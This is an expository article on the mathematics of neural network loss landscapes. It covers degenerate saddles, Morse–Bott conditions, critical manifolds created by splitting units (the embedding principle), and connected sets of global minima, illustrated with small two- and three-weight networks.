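# Degenerate critical points and saddle manifolds in neural network loss landscapes

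## What makes a critical point degenerate

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a set of training inputs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The loss as a function of all the weights is called the loss landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height there.

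Unlike most smooth functions, the loss functions of large networks often have zero slope along whole lines, surfaces and higher-dimensional sets, rather than only at separate points. Some of these sets consist of minima and others of saddle points. Every point on such a set has zero curvature in at least one direction, and critical points with this property are called degenerate. Degenerate saddles can slow training. Flat sets of minima may also be relevant to generalisation, the network's performance on data drawn from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Generalisation is puzzling because most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit the training data, so the data alone do not determine which weights training will find.

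Most training methods rely on the gradient ∇L, the vector of first derivatives of the loss L with respect to the weights, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly takes small steps in the opposite direction, replacing the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but makes the path noisy. Theorists often ignore the noise and let the step size shrink to zero. The weights then follow gradient flow, the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w). Along this path the loss falls at the rate |∇L|², so progress is slow wherever the gradient is small.

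### Minima, saddles and the Hessian

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. It is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, and a saddle point if some points arbitrarily close to it have a lower loss and others a higher one.

Near a critical point w, a small displacement h changes the loss by about ½hᵀHh, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The point is a minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive and a saddle if some are positive and some negative. A critical point is degenerate if at least one eigenvalue is zero, which means that the quadratic approximation is flat along some direction.

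A degenerate critical point can still have a direction of negative curvature, along which the loss falls. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (Innocenti, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard division of saddles into strict and non-strict. The Hessian at a strict saddle has at least one negative eigenvalue, whatever the others are. At a non-strict saddle it has none, and the loss falls only through third- or higher-order terms. A method that uses only first and second derivatives cannot distinguish a non-strict saddle from a minimum.

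Non-strict saddles differ in how flat they are, and the order of a saddle puts a number on this. The idea comes from Anandkumar and Ge (2016), in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, and Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, use the same bound for a class of networks built from tensors. The order of a saddle w is the largest p for which some constant C satisfies

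L(v) ≥ L(w) − C·|v − w|^(p+1)

for every v close to w. The loss can then fall no faster than the distance to the power p+1. Strict saddles have order 1, because a negative eigenvalue lets the loss fall in proportion to the distance squared. A few simple functions show the range of possibilities at the origin.

| Function | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | What the origin is | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
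| x² − y², in the plane | 2, −2 | nondegenerate strict saddle | 1 |
| x² − y², in three dimensions | 2, −2, 0 | degenerate strict saddle, on a line of saddles | 1 |
| y², in the plane | 2, 0 | degenerate minimum, on a line of minima | – |
| x⁴, on the line | 0 | degenerate but isolated minimum | – |
| y³ − 3x²y (the "monkey saddle") | 0, 0 | non-strict saddle | 2 |
| y² + x²y | 2, 0 | non-strict saddle | 3 |

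The last function, one of Anandkumar and Ge's examples, at first rises or stays level along every straight line out of the origin, but it decreases along the curve y = −x²/2, where it equals −x⁴/4. This is why the definition uses distance. Innocenti and colleagues use a shortcut: they find the lowest-order derivative that is negative in some direction and subtract one from its order. The shortcut gives the right answer at the origin of the two small networks below, but here it would incorrectly give 2, because it does not account for the y² term cancelling the third-order decrease from the cubic term.

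Papers define "degenerate" differently. Anandkumar and Ge reserve the word for critical points whose Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no two eigenvalues of opposite sign. The saddle of the second function in the table is strict but not degenerate by their definition, and both by the more common one. A theorem about "degenerate saddles" may therefore cover more or fewer points depending on the definition used.

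### Isolated points and continuous families

A nondegenerate critical point has no other critical points near it. At a small nonzero displacement h from the point, the gradient is Hh plus an error that shrinks faster than |h|, where H is the Hessian at the point. The length of Hh is at least μ|h|, where μ is the smallest absolute value of H's eigenvalues. Since no eigenvalue is zero, μ is positive. Close enough to the point, the error is smaller than μ|h|, so the gradient is not zero.

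A continuous family of critical points must therefore consist of degenerate ones. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of High-Index Saddle Dynamics for Degenerate Saddle Points on Critical Manifolds*, give a direct proof that also identifies the flat directions. If γ(t) is a smooth curve of critical points, then ∇L(γ(t)) = 0 for every t. Differentiating with respect to t gives H·γ′(t) = 0, so the tangent vector γ′(t) is an eigenvector of the Hessian H with eigenvalue zero. At every point of an m-dimensional critical set, the Hessian has at least m zero eigenvalues, one for each independent direction within the set. The number of zero eigenvalues can be large even in small networks. *Hybrid Newton-BFGS high-index saddle dynamics for accelerating saddle-point searches* (2026) describes a network with two inputs and one output that has a 13-dimensional saddle manifold.

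A degenerate critical point can be isolated. The function x⁴ has second derivative 12x², which is zero at the origin, but its gradient, 4x³, is zero nowhere else. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2020) gives a saddle with the same property, the origin of x³ + y³. A zero eigenvalue may therefore come from a flat direction that continues as a line of critical points, or from a direction in which the function changes only at third order or higher.

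### Morse and Morse–Bott functions

A smooth function is a Morse function if all its critical points are nondegenerate. Near each critical point, some choice of coordinates makes the function exactly a constant plus a sum of squares, each with a plus or minus sign. Morse functions are the typical case. Bottman, Cooper and Lerario (2023), in *How regularization affects the geometry of loss functions*, recall the classical result that a Morse function lies arbitrarily close to any bounded smooth function. For instance, adding εx² to x⁴ replaces its degenerate minimum with one nondegenerate minimum if ε is positive, or three nondegenerate critical points if ε is negative.

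Degeneracy is common in network losses, even though it should be rare by that standard. It arises because different weights can give the same function. This redundancy comes from the architecture, so a small change to the data does not remove it.

Morse–Bott functions, the next best case, allow critical points to form smooth manifolds, provided that the Hessian is nondegenerate in every direction perpendicular to the manifold. Its zero eigenvalues then correspond exactly to the directions tangent to the manifold. The landscape looks like a trough or a ridge with an ordinary quadratic cross-section. Luo and colleagues quote the Morse–Bott lemma, by which the function, in suitable local coordinates, is constant along the manifold and varies across it as a sum of plus and minus squares.

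A function can fail to be Morse–Bott in two ways. Its cross-section may be flatter than quadratic, as for x⁴, or its critical set may not be a manifold because several sheets cross. For two-layer networks, *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) identifies some branches of global minima where the loss becomes Morse–Bott once there are enough training samples, and others where it provably does not. Crossing sheets appear even in a network with three weights.

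### Two weights: the output abx

The smallest useful example has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The first weight multiplies the input to give ax, and the second multiplies that to give abx. With a single training example, x = 1 with target 1, and half the squared error as the loss,

L = ½(ab − 1)².

Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, study this loss for a product of any number of weights. More data of the form y = x would only multiply the loss by a constant. The network is overparameterised because it has two weights, a and b, but the data determine only their product ab.

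The gradient is (b(ab − 1), a(ab − 1)), so the critical set consists of the hyperbola ab = 1, where the loss is zero, and the origin, where the loss is ½.

The Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1. On the hyperbola ab = 1, the off-diagonal entries equal 1, so the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0 and the trace is a² + b². The eigenvalues are therefore 0 and a² + b². The eigenvector for 0 is (a, −b), which is tangent to the hyperbola. Moving in this direction raises one weight and lowers the other by the same small percentage, which leaves their product unchanged to first order.

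All these minima compute the same function, but their curvature differs widely. At (1, 1) the nonzero eigenvalue is 2, while at (10, 0.1) it is 100.01. Kreisler and colleagues note that gradient descent with step size η cannot converge to a point whose largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. With a step size of 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent can converge to (1, 1) but not to (10, 0.1).

At the origin, the Hessian has diagonal entries 0 and off-diagonal entries −1, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Along a = b = s, the loss is ½ − s² + ½s⁴, which falls from ½ at s = 0 to zero at s = 1. Along a = −b = s, it is ½ + s² + ½s⁴, which rises as s moves away from 0 in either direction. The origin is therefore a nondegenerate saddle, and it is the only saddle in this landscape. At critical points, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue only on the curve of minima, in the direction tangent to the curve,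 so the loss is Morse–Bott.

### Three weights: the output abcx

One more hidden layer gives the output abcx and the loss

L = ½(abc − 1)².

The gradient is (abc − 1) times the vector (bc, ac, ab). It vanishes on the surface abc = 1, where the loss is zero. It also vanishes where bc, ac and ab are all zero, which requires at least two of the three weights to be zero. These points form the three coordinate axes, where the loss is ½. A point with just one zero weight, such as (1, 1, 0), also has output 0 and loss ½, but it is not critical because changing the zero weight changes the output to first order.

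For any loss of the form ½(f − 1)², the Hessian is ∇f∇fᵀ + (f − 1)∇²f. On the surface of minima, f = 1, so the second term vanishes and leaves the rank-one matrix ∇f∇fᵀ. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0 and b²c² + a²c² + a²b², the last of which equals 3 at (1, 1, 1). The number of zero eigenvalues equals the dimension of the surface, so this part of the critical set meets the Morse–Bott condition.

At a point (t, 0, 0) on the first axis, with t not zero, the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one in b and c, which equals −t. The Hessian therefore has eigenvalues t, −t and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the axis, as it must on a line of critical points. One of t and −t is negative, so the point is a strict saddle as well as a degenerate one. For positive t, the loss decreases at first when b and c increase together from zero, since its value at (t, s, s) is ½ −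 ts² + ½t²s⁴. For negative t, b and c must take opposite signs for the loss to decrease.

The negative curvature at (t, 0, 0) approaches zero as t does. It is −1 at (1, 0, 0) and −0.01 at (0.01, 0, 0). The axis therefore consists of strict saddles, but their negative curvature can be arbitrarily close to zero, which affects how long gradient descent takes to leave them.

At the origin, where the axes cross, the whole Hessian is zero. Expanding the loss gives ½ − abc + ½(abc)², and the first term that varies is cubic. At a distance r from the origin, the product abc is at most r³/(3√3), reached when the three weights are equal. The loss can therefore fall at most in proportion to r³, so the origin is a non-strict saddle of order 2. The Morse–Bott description does not hold there either, because three lines crossing at a point do not form a manifold, and the Hessian has three zero eigenvalues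 but each line accounts for only one.

The change from two weights to three follows a general rule. Linear networks only multiply their input by successive weight matrices. Innocenti and colleagues recall that the Hessian at the origin of such a network has both positive and negative eigenvalues with one hidden layer, and is zero with more than one. The origin is a saddle whose order equals the number of hidden layers. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also treats the origin in nonlinear networks as a high-order saddle whose Hessian need not have a negative eigenvalue.

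Sets of critical points also cross in nonlinear networks. Cooper considers deep networks with a smooth activation function that maps zero to zero. She sets the weights of the last layer and one earlier layer to zero, along with the biases from that earlier layer through the last hidden layer, and chooses the output bias to balance the errors. Every such point is critical. Each choice of earlier layer gives a different flat space of critical points, and these spaces meet where two earlier layers are both zero. At those intersections, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue, from the output bias, and all its other eigenvalues are zero.

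### What a penalty on the weights changes

Practitioners often add a small penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss, which is called weight decay or L2 regularisation. Weight settings that compute the same function then have different losses if their squared sizes differ. Adding ε(a² + b²) to the two-weight loss, with ε between 0 and ½, replaces the hyperbola of minima with just two, at a = b = ±√(1 − 2ε). The eigenvalues there are 4ε and 2 − 4ε, so the previously flat direction now curves slightly upward.

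Bottman and colleagues prove more generally that if each weight has its own penalty coefficient, almost any choice of coefficients makes the loss of a network with smooth activations a Morse function, whatever the architecture. The proof does not cover the ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero. The result also does not carry over to linear networks with the usual penalty, which uses one coefficient for all weights. When a layer has several hidden units, they can be rotated into one another without changing the output or the sum of squared weights, so continuous families of critical points remain. The two-weight network avoids this only because it has a single hidden unit. Bottman and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the usual penalty does give a Morse function for nonlinear networks with enough data.

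A Morse loss is not necessarily easier to train on. Adding ε(a² + b² + c²) to the three-weight loss removes the lines of saddles and makes the Hessian at the origin 2ε times the identity matrix. The origin becomes a nondegenerate local minimum, because the quadratic penalty outweighs the cubic term −abc close to zero. With ε = 0.01, gradient flow that starts with three equal positive weights below about 0.02 converges to zero, but without the penalty it would reach a perfect fit.

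## How redundant weights create lines and surfaces of saddle points

Different weights can give the same function for two reasons. One is a symmetry, which is an operation on the weights that leaves the function unchanged whatever the weights are. The other is redundancy that exists only at special settings of the weights, such as when a hidden unit has no effect on the output or two hidden units compute the same function. Both produce degenerate critical points, but most saddle manifolds in nonlinear networks come from redundancy at special settings.

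### Symmetries

A hidden layer adds up the contributions of its units, so swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights does not change the function. A layer with m different units therefore has m! equivalent arrangements. If the activation is an odd function, such as tanh, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, recall a proof that tanh networks with one hidden layer have no other analytic symmetries.

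Swaps and sign changes are discrete, so they turn one critical point into many separate copies but do not join the copies into a line. These symmetries matter where two units have identical weights. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, show that the two units then have identical gradients, so gradient flow never separates them. Such a point can more easily be critical because symmetry alone makes the gradient zero in the directions that would separate the units.

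Continuous symmetries create lines and surfaces of critical points. The ReLU activation outputs max(0, t), so scaling its input by a positive number c scales its output by c. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Linear networks have more symmetries, because W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) for any invertible matrix A. A symmetry of the loss maps critical points to critical points, so any critical point that a continuous symmetry moves lies on a curve of critical points.

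Both possibilities occur in the two small networks. In the network with output abx, replacing (a, b) with (ca, b/c) moves each minimum along the hyperbola ab = 1 but leaves the saddle at the origin fixed, and that saddle is isolated. In the network with output abcx, multiplying the three weights by any three nonzero numbers whose product is 1 leaves the output unchanged. Such rescalings take the saddle (1, 0, 0) to (t, 0, 0) for every nonzero t, which gives the whole line of saddles except the origin.

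A tanh network has no continuous symmetry of this kind, yet it has lines of critical points too.

### Splitting one unit into two

Fukumizu and Amari found these lines by comparing a network with a slightly narrower one. Their networks have one hidden layer and one output,

f(x) = v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

where φ is the activation, wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j, and vⱼ is its output weight. The input x includes a constant 1, so that wⱼ also contains the unit's bias. Let eᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. For half the squared error, eᵢ is simply the prediction minus the target. The gradients are

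∂L/∂vⱼ = Σᵢ eᵢ φ(wⱼ·xᵢ)

∂L/∂wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ eᵢ φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Suppose the narrow network is at a critical point. We can replace any unit that has input weights u and output weight v with two units that both have input weights u, and give them output weights γv and (1 − γ)v for any number γ. Together they contribute γvφ(u·x) + (1 − γ)vφ(u·x) = vφ(u·x), so the output and all the errors eᵢ stay the same.

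The gradients also stay at zero. The derivative with respect to each new output weight is Σᵢ eᵢφ(u·xᵢ), which was already zero in the narrow network. The derivatives with respect to the two sets of input weights are γ and 1 − γ times the old derivative, which was also zero. Nothing else in the network has changed. If v is not zero, varying γ traces out a straight line of critical points in the wider network, all with the same loss. The argument works for any data and any differentiable activation and loss.

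Fukumizu and Amari also give a construction that adds an idle unit, whose input and output weights are all zero and whose bias can take any value. Its activation is then the same constant on every example. The derivative with respect to its output weight is that constant times Σᵢ eᵢ, which is zero because the narrow network's output bias is at a critical value. Varying the idle unit's bias gives another line of critical points.

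A point can compute the same function as a critical point without being critical itself. A unit with zero output weight can have any input weights without affecting the output, but the loss's derivative with respect to its output weight, Σᵢ eᵢφ(w·xᵢ), is usually nonzero. Most points in this larger set of equivalent weights therefore have a nonzero gradient.

### Minima and saddles on the same line

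Suppose the critical point of the narrow network is a local minimum with a positive definite Hessian. Whether it remains a minimum after the split depends on what happens when the two copies move apart. Shift the input weights of the first copy from u to u + (1 − γ)d and those of the second to u − γd, where d is a small vector. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the second-order terms change the loss by

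½ γ(1 − γ) dᵀAd, where A = v Σᵢ eᵢ φ″(u·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

In the remaining directions, the loss is either constant (along the line) or has positive curvature (for changes in the narrow network's own weights). The type of critical point therefore depends on the signs of γ(1 − γ) and of the eigenvalues of A.

| Eigenvalues of A | Local minima | Saddles |
|---|---|---|
| all positive | 0 < γ < 1 | the rest of the line |
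| all negative | γ < 0 and γ > 1 | 0 ≤ γ ≤ 1 |
| some positive, some negative | none | the whole line |

A single line can therefore contain both minima and saddles, all of which compute the same function. Unless A is zero, the line cannot consist entirely of minima, because γ(1 − γ) is positive at some points on it and negative at others. For a linear activation, φ″ is zero, so A is zero and the theorem does not apply.

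Fukumizu and Amari tested this on a network with one input, two logistic hidden units and no biases. A is then a single number, so part of the line consists of minima unless A is zero. The target was a function that two hidden units could represent, plus slight noise. The best fit with one unit had input weight 0.475 and output weight 0.984, and A was 1.910. They split the unit equally and evaluated the loss at a million random points nearby. The loss was higher at all of them, consistent with the local minimum that the theorem predicts, although two units could fit the target much better.

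With more inputs, A has more eigenvalues, so they are more likely to include both signs. In a second experiment, with two inputs and three tanh units, A often had one positive and one negative eigenvalue. All its eigenvalues had the same sign only for some data sets and starting weights.

The minima also disappear when the network has more than one output. A unit's output weights then form a vector v, and dividing v between two copies of the unit preserves the function whenever the two parts add up to v. However, the gradient generally stays zero only if both parts are proportional to v. Every point on the critical line therefore has neighbours with the same loss and a nonzero gradient. Small steps from these neighbours can reach both lower and higher losses, so the point on the line must be a saddle. By the same reasoning, all the points with an idle unit are saddles, even with one output,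 because a slight change to the idle unit's input weights leaves the loss unchanged but usually makes the gradient nonzero.

### The embedding principle

The splitting construction also works inside deep networks. It copies a unit's incoming weights and divides all its outgoing weights between the original and the copy in the ratio γ to 1 − γ, so the next layer receives the same signal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, use this to prove that the loss landscape of a fully connected network contains the critical points of every narrower network of the same depth, with their output functions unchanged. If the wider network has K extra units, and no layer of the narrow network has all its weights at zero, each of these points becomes a flat K-dimensional set of critical points.

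Even an underparameterised network, with far too few weights to fit its data, has these zero eigenvalues if a narrower network has a critical point to embed. A narrower classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss may have only approximate critical points, because the loss may keep falling as the weights grow without limit.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units until the gradient was almost exactly zero, then split one unit into two or three equal parts. Each added unit gave the Hessian one more zero eigenvalue. On a synthetic curve-fitting problem, the number of negative eigenvalues went from 0 to 1 to 2, so a minimum of the small network had become a strict saddle. On the Iris data set of flower measurements, the starting point was already a saddle, and the number went from 3 to 5 to 7.

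More generally, *Embedding Principle* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that embedding a critical point in a wider network never reduces the number of negative, zero or positive Hessian eigenvalues. A strict saddle therefore stays a strict saddle, while a minimum may turn into one. The paper also shows that some embedding makes the critical point a strict saddle unless a certain part of its Hessian is zero. This condition is hard to meet because, by the splitting formula, any nonzero A gives negative curvature for a suitable choice of γ. These results may help explain why wide networks are easier to train, but they cover only critical points inherited from narrower networks, and a wide network can also have new ones.

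Zhang, Li and colleagues found a broader family of embeddings as well, which makes the critical sets larger when adjacent layers both gain units. If layer l gains Kₗ units and K is the total, their rough estimate of the dimension is

K + Σₗ KₗKₗ₋₁.

The additional terms count the connections between new units in neighbouring layers, which can vary in ways that cancel out.

The 13-dimensional saddle manifold mentioned earlier fits this formula. In *Hybrid Newton-BFGS high-index saddle dynamics for accelerating saddle-point searches*, the narrow tanh network has 30 weights and four hidden layers of widths 2, 2, 2 and 3. The wide one has 100 weights and hidden layers of widths 10, 2, 7 and 3. The first hidden layer gains eight units and the third gains five, so K = 13. No two adjacent layers both gain units, so the additional terms are zero.

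The researchers trained the narrow network to a local minimum on 400 examples, then split its units to reach the wider size. At the resulting point, the Hessian has 31 negative, 13 zero and 56 positive eigenvalues, so the local minimum has become a strict saddle. All 13 zero eigenvalues correspond to directions along the manifold, so the Morse–Bott condition holds there despite the network's depth.

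A single critical point of a narrow network appears in many places in a wider one, because any unit can be a copy of any other. Suppose a network with one hidden layer and one output has a critical point with r different units, none of them idle. In a network of width m, this point produces one flat set for every way of assigning the m units to the r input weight vectors, with each vector used at least once. For r = 3 and m = 4 there are 36 flat sets, each a line. For r = 5 and m = 10 there are 5,103,000, each of dimension 5. Şimşek and colleagues compare these counts with the number of flat pieces that make up the global minima. When a network is only slightly wider than it needs to be, the critical sets inherited from networks too narrow to fit the data far outnumber the pieces of the global minima. In a much wider network, the pieces of the global minima far outnumber those critical sets.

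### Convolutional kernels, attention heads and linear units

Splitting needs only a layer that adds up the contributions of similar units. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, write such a layer as a sum of terms φ(z; uᵢ)vᵢ, one for each unit, where z is the layer's input. The computations before and after the layer can be any differentiable functions. A unit may be a neuron or a convolutional kernel, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. It may also be an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. For an attention head, uᵢ contains the key and query weights, which determine how much each position counts, and vᵢ contains the value weights.

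They give four ways to add a unit to a layer of r units without changing the network's function or making the gradient nonzero. The more structure φ has, the more freedom there is in how the unit can be added.

| Condition on φ | The new unit's weights | Change to the existing units | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | uᵢ and γvᵢ | vᵢ becomes (1 − γ)vᵢ | 1 |
| zero for every input at some u₀ | u₀ and 0 | none | 0 |
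| scales in proportion to u | αuᵢ and βvᵢ | vᵢ becomes (1 − αβ)vᵢ | 2 |
| linear in u | u = Σ pᵢuᵢ and v = Σ qᵢvᵢ | each vᵢ becomes vᵢ − pᵢv | 2r |

The first row is Fukumizu and Amari's split, and the second is a version of their idle unit. The third covers ReLU units, for which α cannot be negative, and the fourth covers linear networks. In each case the wide network's gradients are combinations of the narrow network's gradients, which are all zero. Zhang, Saxe and Latham needed the last three rows because training in their examples approached saddles of those types rather than saddles from the plain split.

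The second row explains the isolated saddle in the abx network. With no hidden units, the network would always output zero. Adding one unit with a = b = 0 keeps the output at zero and leaves neither weight free to vary, so the saddle is a single point.

The rows that apply to an attention head depend on its design. Standard attention uses a softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, so a head whose key and query weights are all zero still averages its inputs. It therefore does not satisfy the second condition, and only plain splitting applies out of the four. Linear attention omits the softmax, so such a head outputs zero and the second row applies as well.

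A linear network with two inputs and two outputs shows how the fourth row produces a surface. The targets are 2x₁ and x₂, and the loss is half the sum of squared differences between the entries of the network's overall 2 × 2 matrix and those of the target matrix. With one hidden unit, the network can represent only matrices of rank at most one. Its lowest loss is ½, reached when it fits the first target exactly and outputs zero for the second.

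Now suppose the network has two hidden units. Unit i has weight αᵢ from the first input and βᵢ to the first output, and no connection to the second input or the second output. The function is unchanged whenever α₁β₁ + α₂β₂ = 2, which defines a three-dimensional surface in the space of eight weights. Every point on this surface is critical because the only remaining error is in how the second output depends on the second input, and changing any single weight cannot connect the two.

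Changing two kinds of weight together can lower the loss. If the units have weights −sβ₂ and sβ₁ from the second input, and −sα₂ and sα₁ to the second output, the effects on the other three entries of the matrix cancel and the missing entry becomes 2s². The loss is then ½(1 − 2s²)², which is below ½ for any small nonzero s, so every point on the surface is a strict saddle.

### Saddles that depend on the data

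All the embeddings above set the new unit's weights using only the narrow network's weights, not the data. In *Geometry of Critical Sets and Existence of Saddle Branches*, Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2024) describe every critical point at which a two-layer network computes a given function with nonzero loss. Their results apply to networks with one output and an analytic, non-polynomial activation, such as tanh. They find additional critical points where some units have zero output weight. The input weights w of each such unit must satisfy Σᵢ eᵢφ(w·xᵢ) = 0. This is one equation in d input weights, so its solutions can form a set of dimension up to d − 1.

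They illustrate this with an exponential activation and four examples. The targets are 1 at the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 at (1, 1) and (1, −1). A single unit with output weight 1 and input weights (−log 3, 0) gives the outputs ⅓, 1, ⅓ and ⅓, so the errors are −⅔, 0, ⅓ and ⅓. Both gradients are zero. Now add a unit with output weight zero and input weights (s, t). The sum in the condition is

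⅔ eˢ(cosh t − 1),

which is zero exactly when t = 0. The unused unit can therefore sit anywhere on the line (s, 0), whereas splitting the first unit would allow only s = −log 3.

All these points are saddles. If t moves slightly away from zero, the loss does not change, but its slope with respect to the new unit's output weight becomes positive. A small negative output weight then lowers the loss and a small positive one raises it. Zhang, Zhang and Luo prove the same for every critical point with nonzero loss and at least one unused unit, and they call these sets saddle branches. The branches connect to the sets produced by splitting. In the example, one can move s continuously to −log 3 without changing the loss, which makes the unused unit a copy of the first. One can then move output weight from one unit to the other.

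Saddle branches can have many more dimensions than the sets that splitting produces. For odd activations such as tanh, each unused unit adds d − 1 dimensions, where d is the number of inputs, while each duplicate adds only one. If the inputs are the 784 pixels of a small digit image, each unused unit adds 783 dimensions.

However, the position of a saddle branch changes with the data. In *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting*, Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025) fix the weights of a narrow network and consider every data set for which those weights are critical. They then look at settings of the wide network that compute the same function. A setting is sample-independent if it is critical for all of these data sets and sample-dependent if it is critical for only some of them.

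Splitting always gives sample-independent points. For suitable targets, sample-dependent points also exist when the number of examples exceeds the number of weights in the narrow network by more than one. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, the 2025 paper proves that all sample-dependent points with nonzero loss are saddles, as long as no input is zero and no two inputs are equal or opposite. Any poor local minimum that such a network inherits from a narrower one must therefore come from duplicated units, possibly with reversed signs. For deeper networks, the paper proves only that some sample-dependent points are saddles.

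### Deep networks with zero layers

The 2025 paper also shows that earlier embeddings do not produce all the sample-independent points. Its example has three hidden layers and works for activations that map zero to zero. If the first two layers of weights are zero, the output is zero and every gradient vanishes, whatever the weights in the last two layers. Adding a unit to the third hidden layer adds weights that can also take any value. The earlier embeddings reach only some of these values because they tie the new unit's weights to the existing ones.

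Cooper's critical sets, in which the last layer and an earlier one are zero, arise for a similar reason. Constructing them doesn't require finding a critical point of a narrower network. Changing a single weight affects the output only if a signal reaches that weight and a path leads from it to the output. The zero last layer blocks the path from every earlier weight. The earlier zero layer, along with the zero biases that follow it, keeps any signal from reaching the last layer. All the other weights can take any value.

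The abcx network is a small example of the same pattern. On the axis (t, 0, 0), no path leads from the first weight to the output, and on (0, 0, t), no signal reaches the last weight. On (0, t, 0), no signal reaches the middle weight and no path leads from it to the output.

These sets are very large in wide networks. With ℓ layers of weights and m units in each hidden layer, Cooper's formula gives a flat set of dimension (ℓ − 2)m² when the zero layers are the first and the last, because all the weights between hidden layers remain free. For example, a network with ten inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 21,401 weights and biases, and its flat set has dimension 20,000. The network computes the same constant function at every point in this set.

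If the second layer is zero too, 10,000 weights are still free. The Hessian at these points has 21,400 zero eigenvalues, more than half of which correspond to directions that leave the 10,000-dimensional set. The Morse–Bott condition therefore fails, as it does at the origin of the abcx network.

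## Connected surfaces of global minima, and how flat trained networks are

The global minima of an overparameterised network also form flat sets. For a network with n weights and one output to fit d training examples perfectly, its weights must satisfy d equations, one per example. Each equation usually removes one dimension from the n-dimensional weight space, leaving a set of global minima of dimension n − d.

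*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) shows that the perfect fits form a smooth manifold of dimension n − d if the map from the n weights to the d errors has a first-derivative matrix of rank d at every perfect fit. The rank can be lower for particular data, but by Sard's theorem this happens only for a set of targets of measure zero, so an arbitrarily small change to the targets restores rank d.

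The two small networks match the count. With one example, the minima of abx form a curve (2 − 1 = 1) and those of abcx form a surface (3 − 1 = 2). The network abx also shows why the targets may need a small change. If its target is 0 instead of 1, the perfect fits satisfy ab = 0 and form two crossing lines, which is not a manifold. Any nonzero target, however close to 0, gives a hyperbola, which is a manifold.

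The theorem assumes a smooth activation, distinct inputs and more weights than examples, and it allows the set of perfect fits to be empty. Suppose the model abcx is trained on two examples, x = 1 with target 1 and x = 2 with target 2. The second equation repeats the first, so the minima still form a surface instead of the predicted curve. If one target changes slightly, no choice of weights fits both examples.

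To guarantee a fit, Cooper requires at least d units in the last hidden layer and an activation that is zero for negative inputs and rises smoothly for positive ones. She sets the input weights and biases so that the first unit responds to every example, the second to all but the first, and so on. She then solves for the output weights one at a time to fit all the targets.

At the minima she describes, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero ones, so the loss is Morse–Bott there. With ℓ outputs, there are ℓd equations instead of d. The result covers squared error and similar losses but not cross-entropy, because a classifier that gets every training label right can usually keep lowering that loss by making its weights larger, and so never reaches a minimum.

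### One spare unit joins separate minima

A dimension count does not determine whether the minima are connected. The hyperbola ab = 1 has two branches, one through (1, 1) and one through (−1, −1). Any path between them crosses a = 0, where the loss is ½.

A second hidden unit removes this barrier. The output becomes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and the weights can follow the path

(a₁, b₁) = (cos θ, cos θ), (a₂, b₂) = (sin θ, sin θ).

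Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the fit is perfect for every θ. As θ goes from 0 to π, the first unit moves from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), while the second starts and ends at zero.

Şimşek and colleagues prove a general version for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose r units are just enough to fit the data and the solution is unique up to the order of the units. The r! orderings are then isolated minima, but adding one unit joins them into a single connected set. The spare unit has output weight zero, so its input weights can move freely until they match those of another unit. Output weight can then shift from that unit to its copy until the original becomes the spare. Repeating this can put the units in any order. In a deeper network, one extra unit in every hidden layer is enough to connect the orderings.

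The set of minima consists of many flat pieces that meet one another. For r = 3 and a width of 4 there are 60 pieces, of which 36 have a duplicated unit and 24 have a spare one. As noted earlier, the critical sets inherited from narrower networks outnumber these pieces in a slightly overparameterised network, but not in a very wide one. Şimşek and colleagues work out the ratio. For large r, a critical point of a network k units short of r gives about

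rᵏ / (2ᵏ(h + 1)(h + 2)…(h + k))

times as many flat sets as there are pieces of the minimum, where h is the number of units beyond r.

For r = 30 and width 31, their exact formulas imply that each critical point of a 29-unit network gives 6.6 times as many flat sets as the minimum has pieces, and each critical point of a 28-unit network gives about 30 times as many. At width 300, by contrast, all the inherited sets together number fewer than one for every 25,000 pieces of the minimum, provided the narrower networks do not have too many different critical points.

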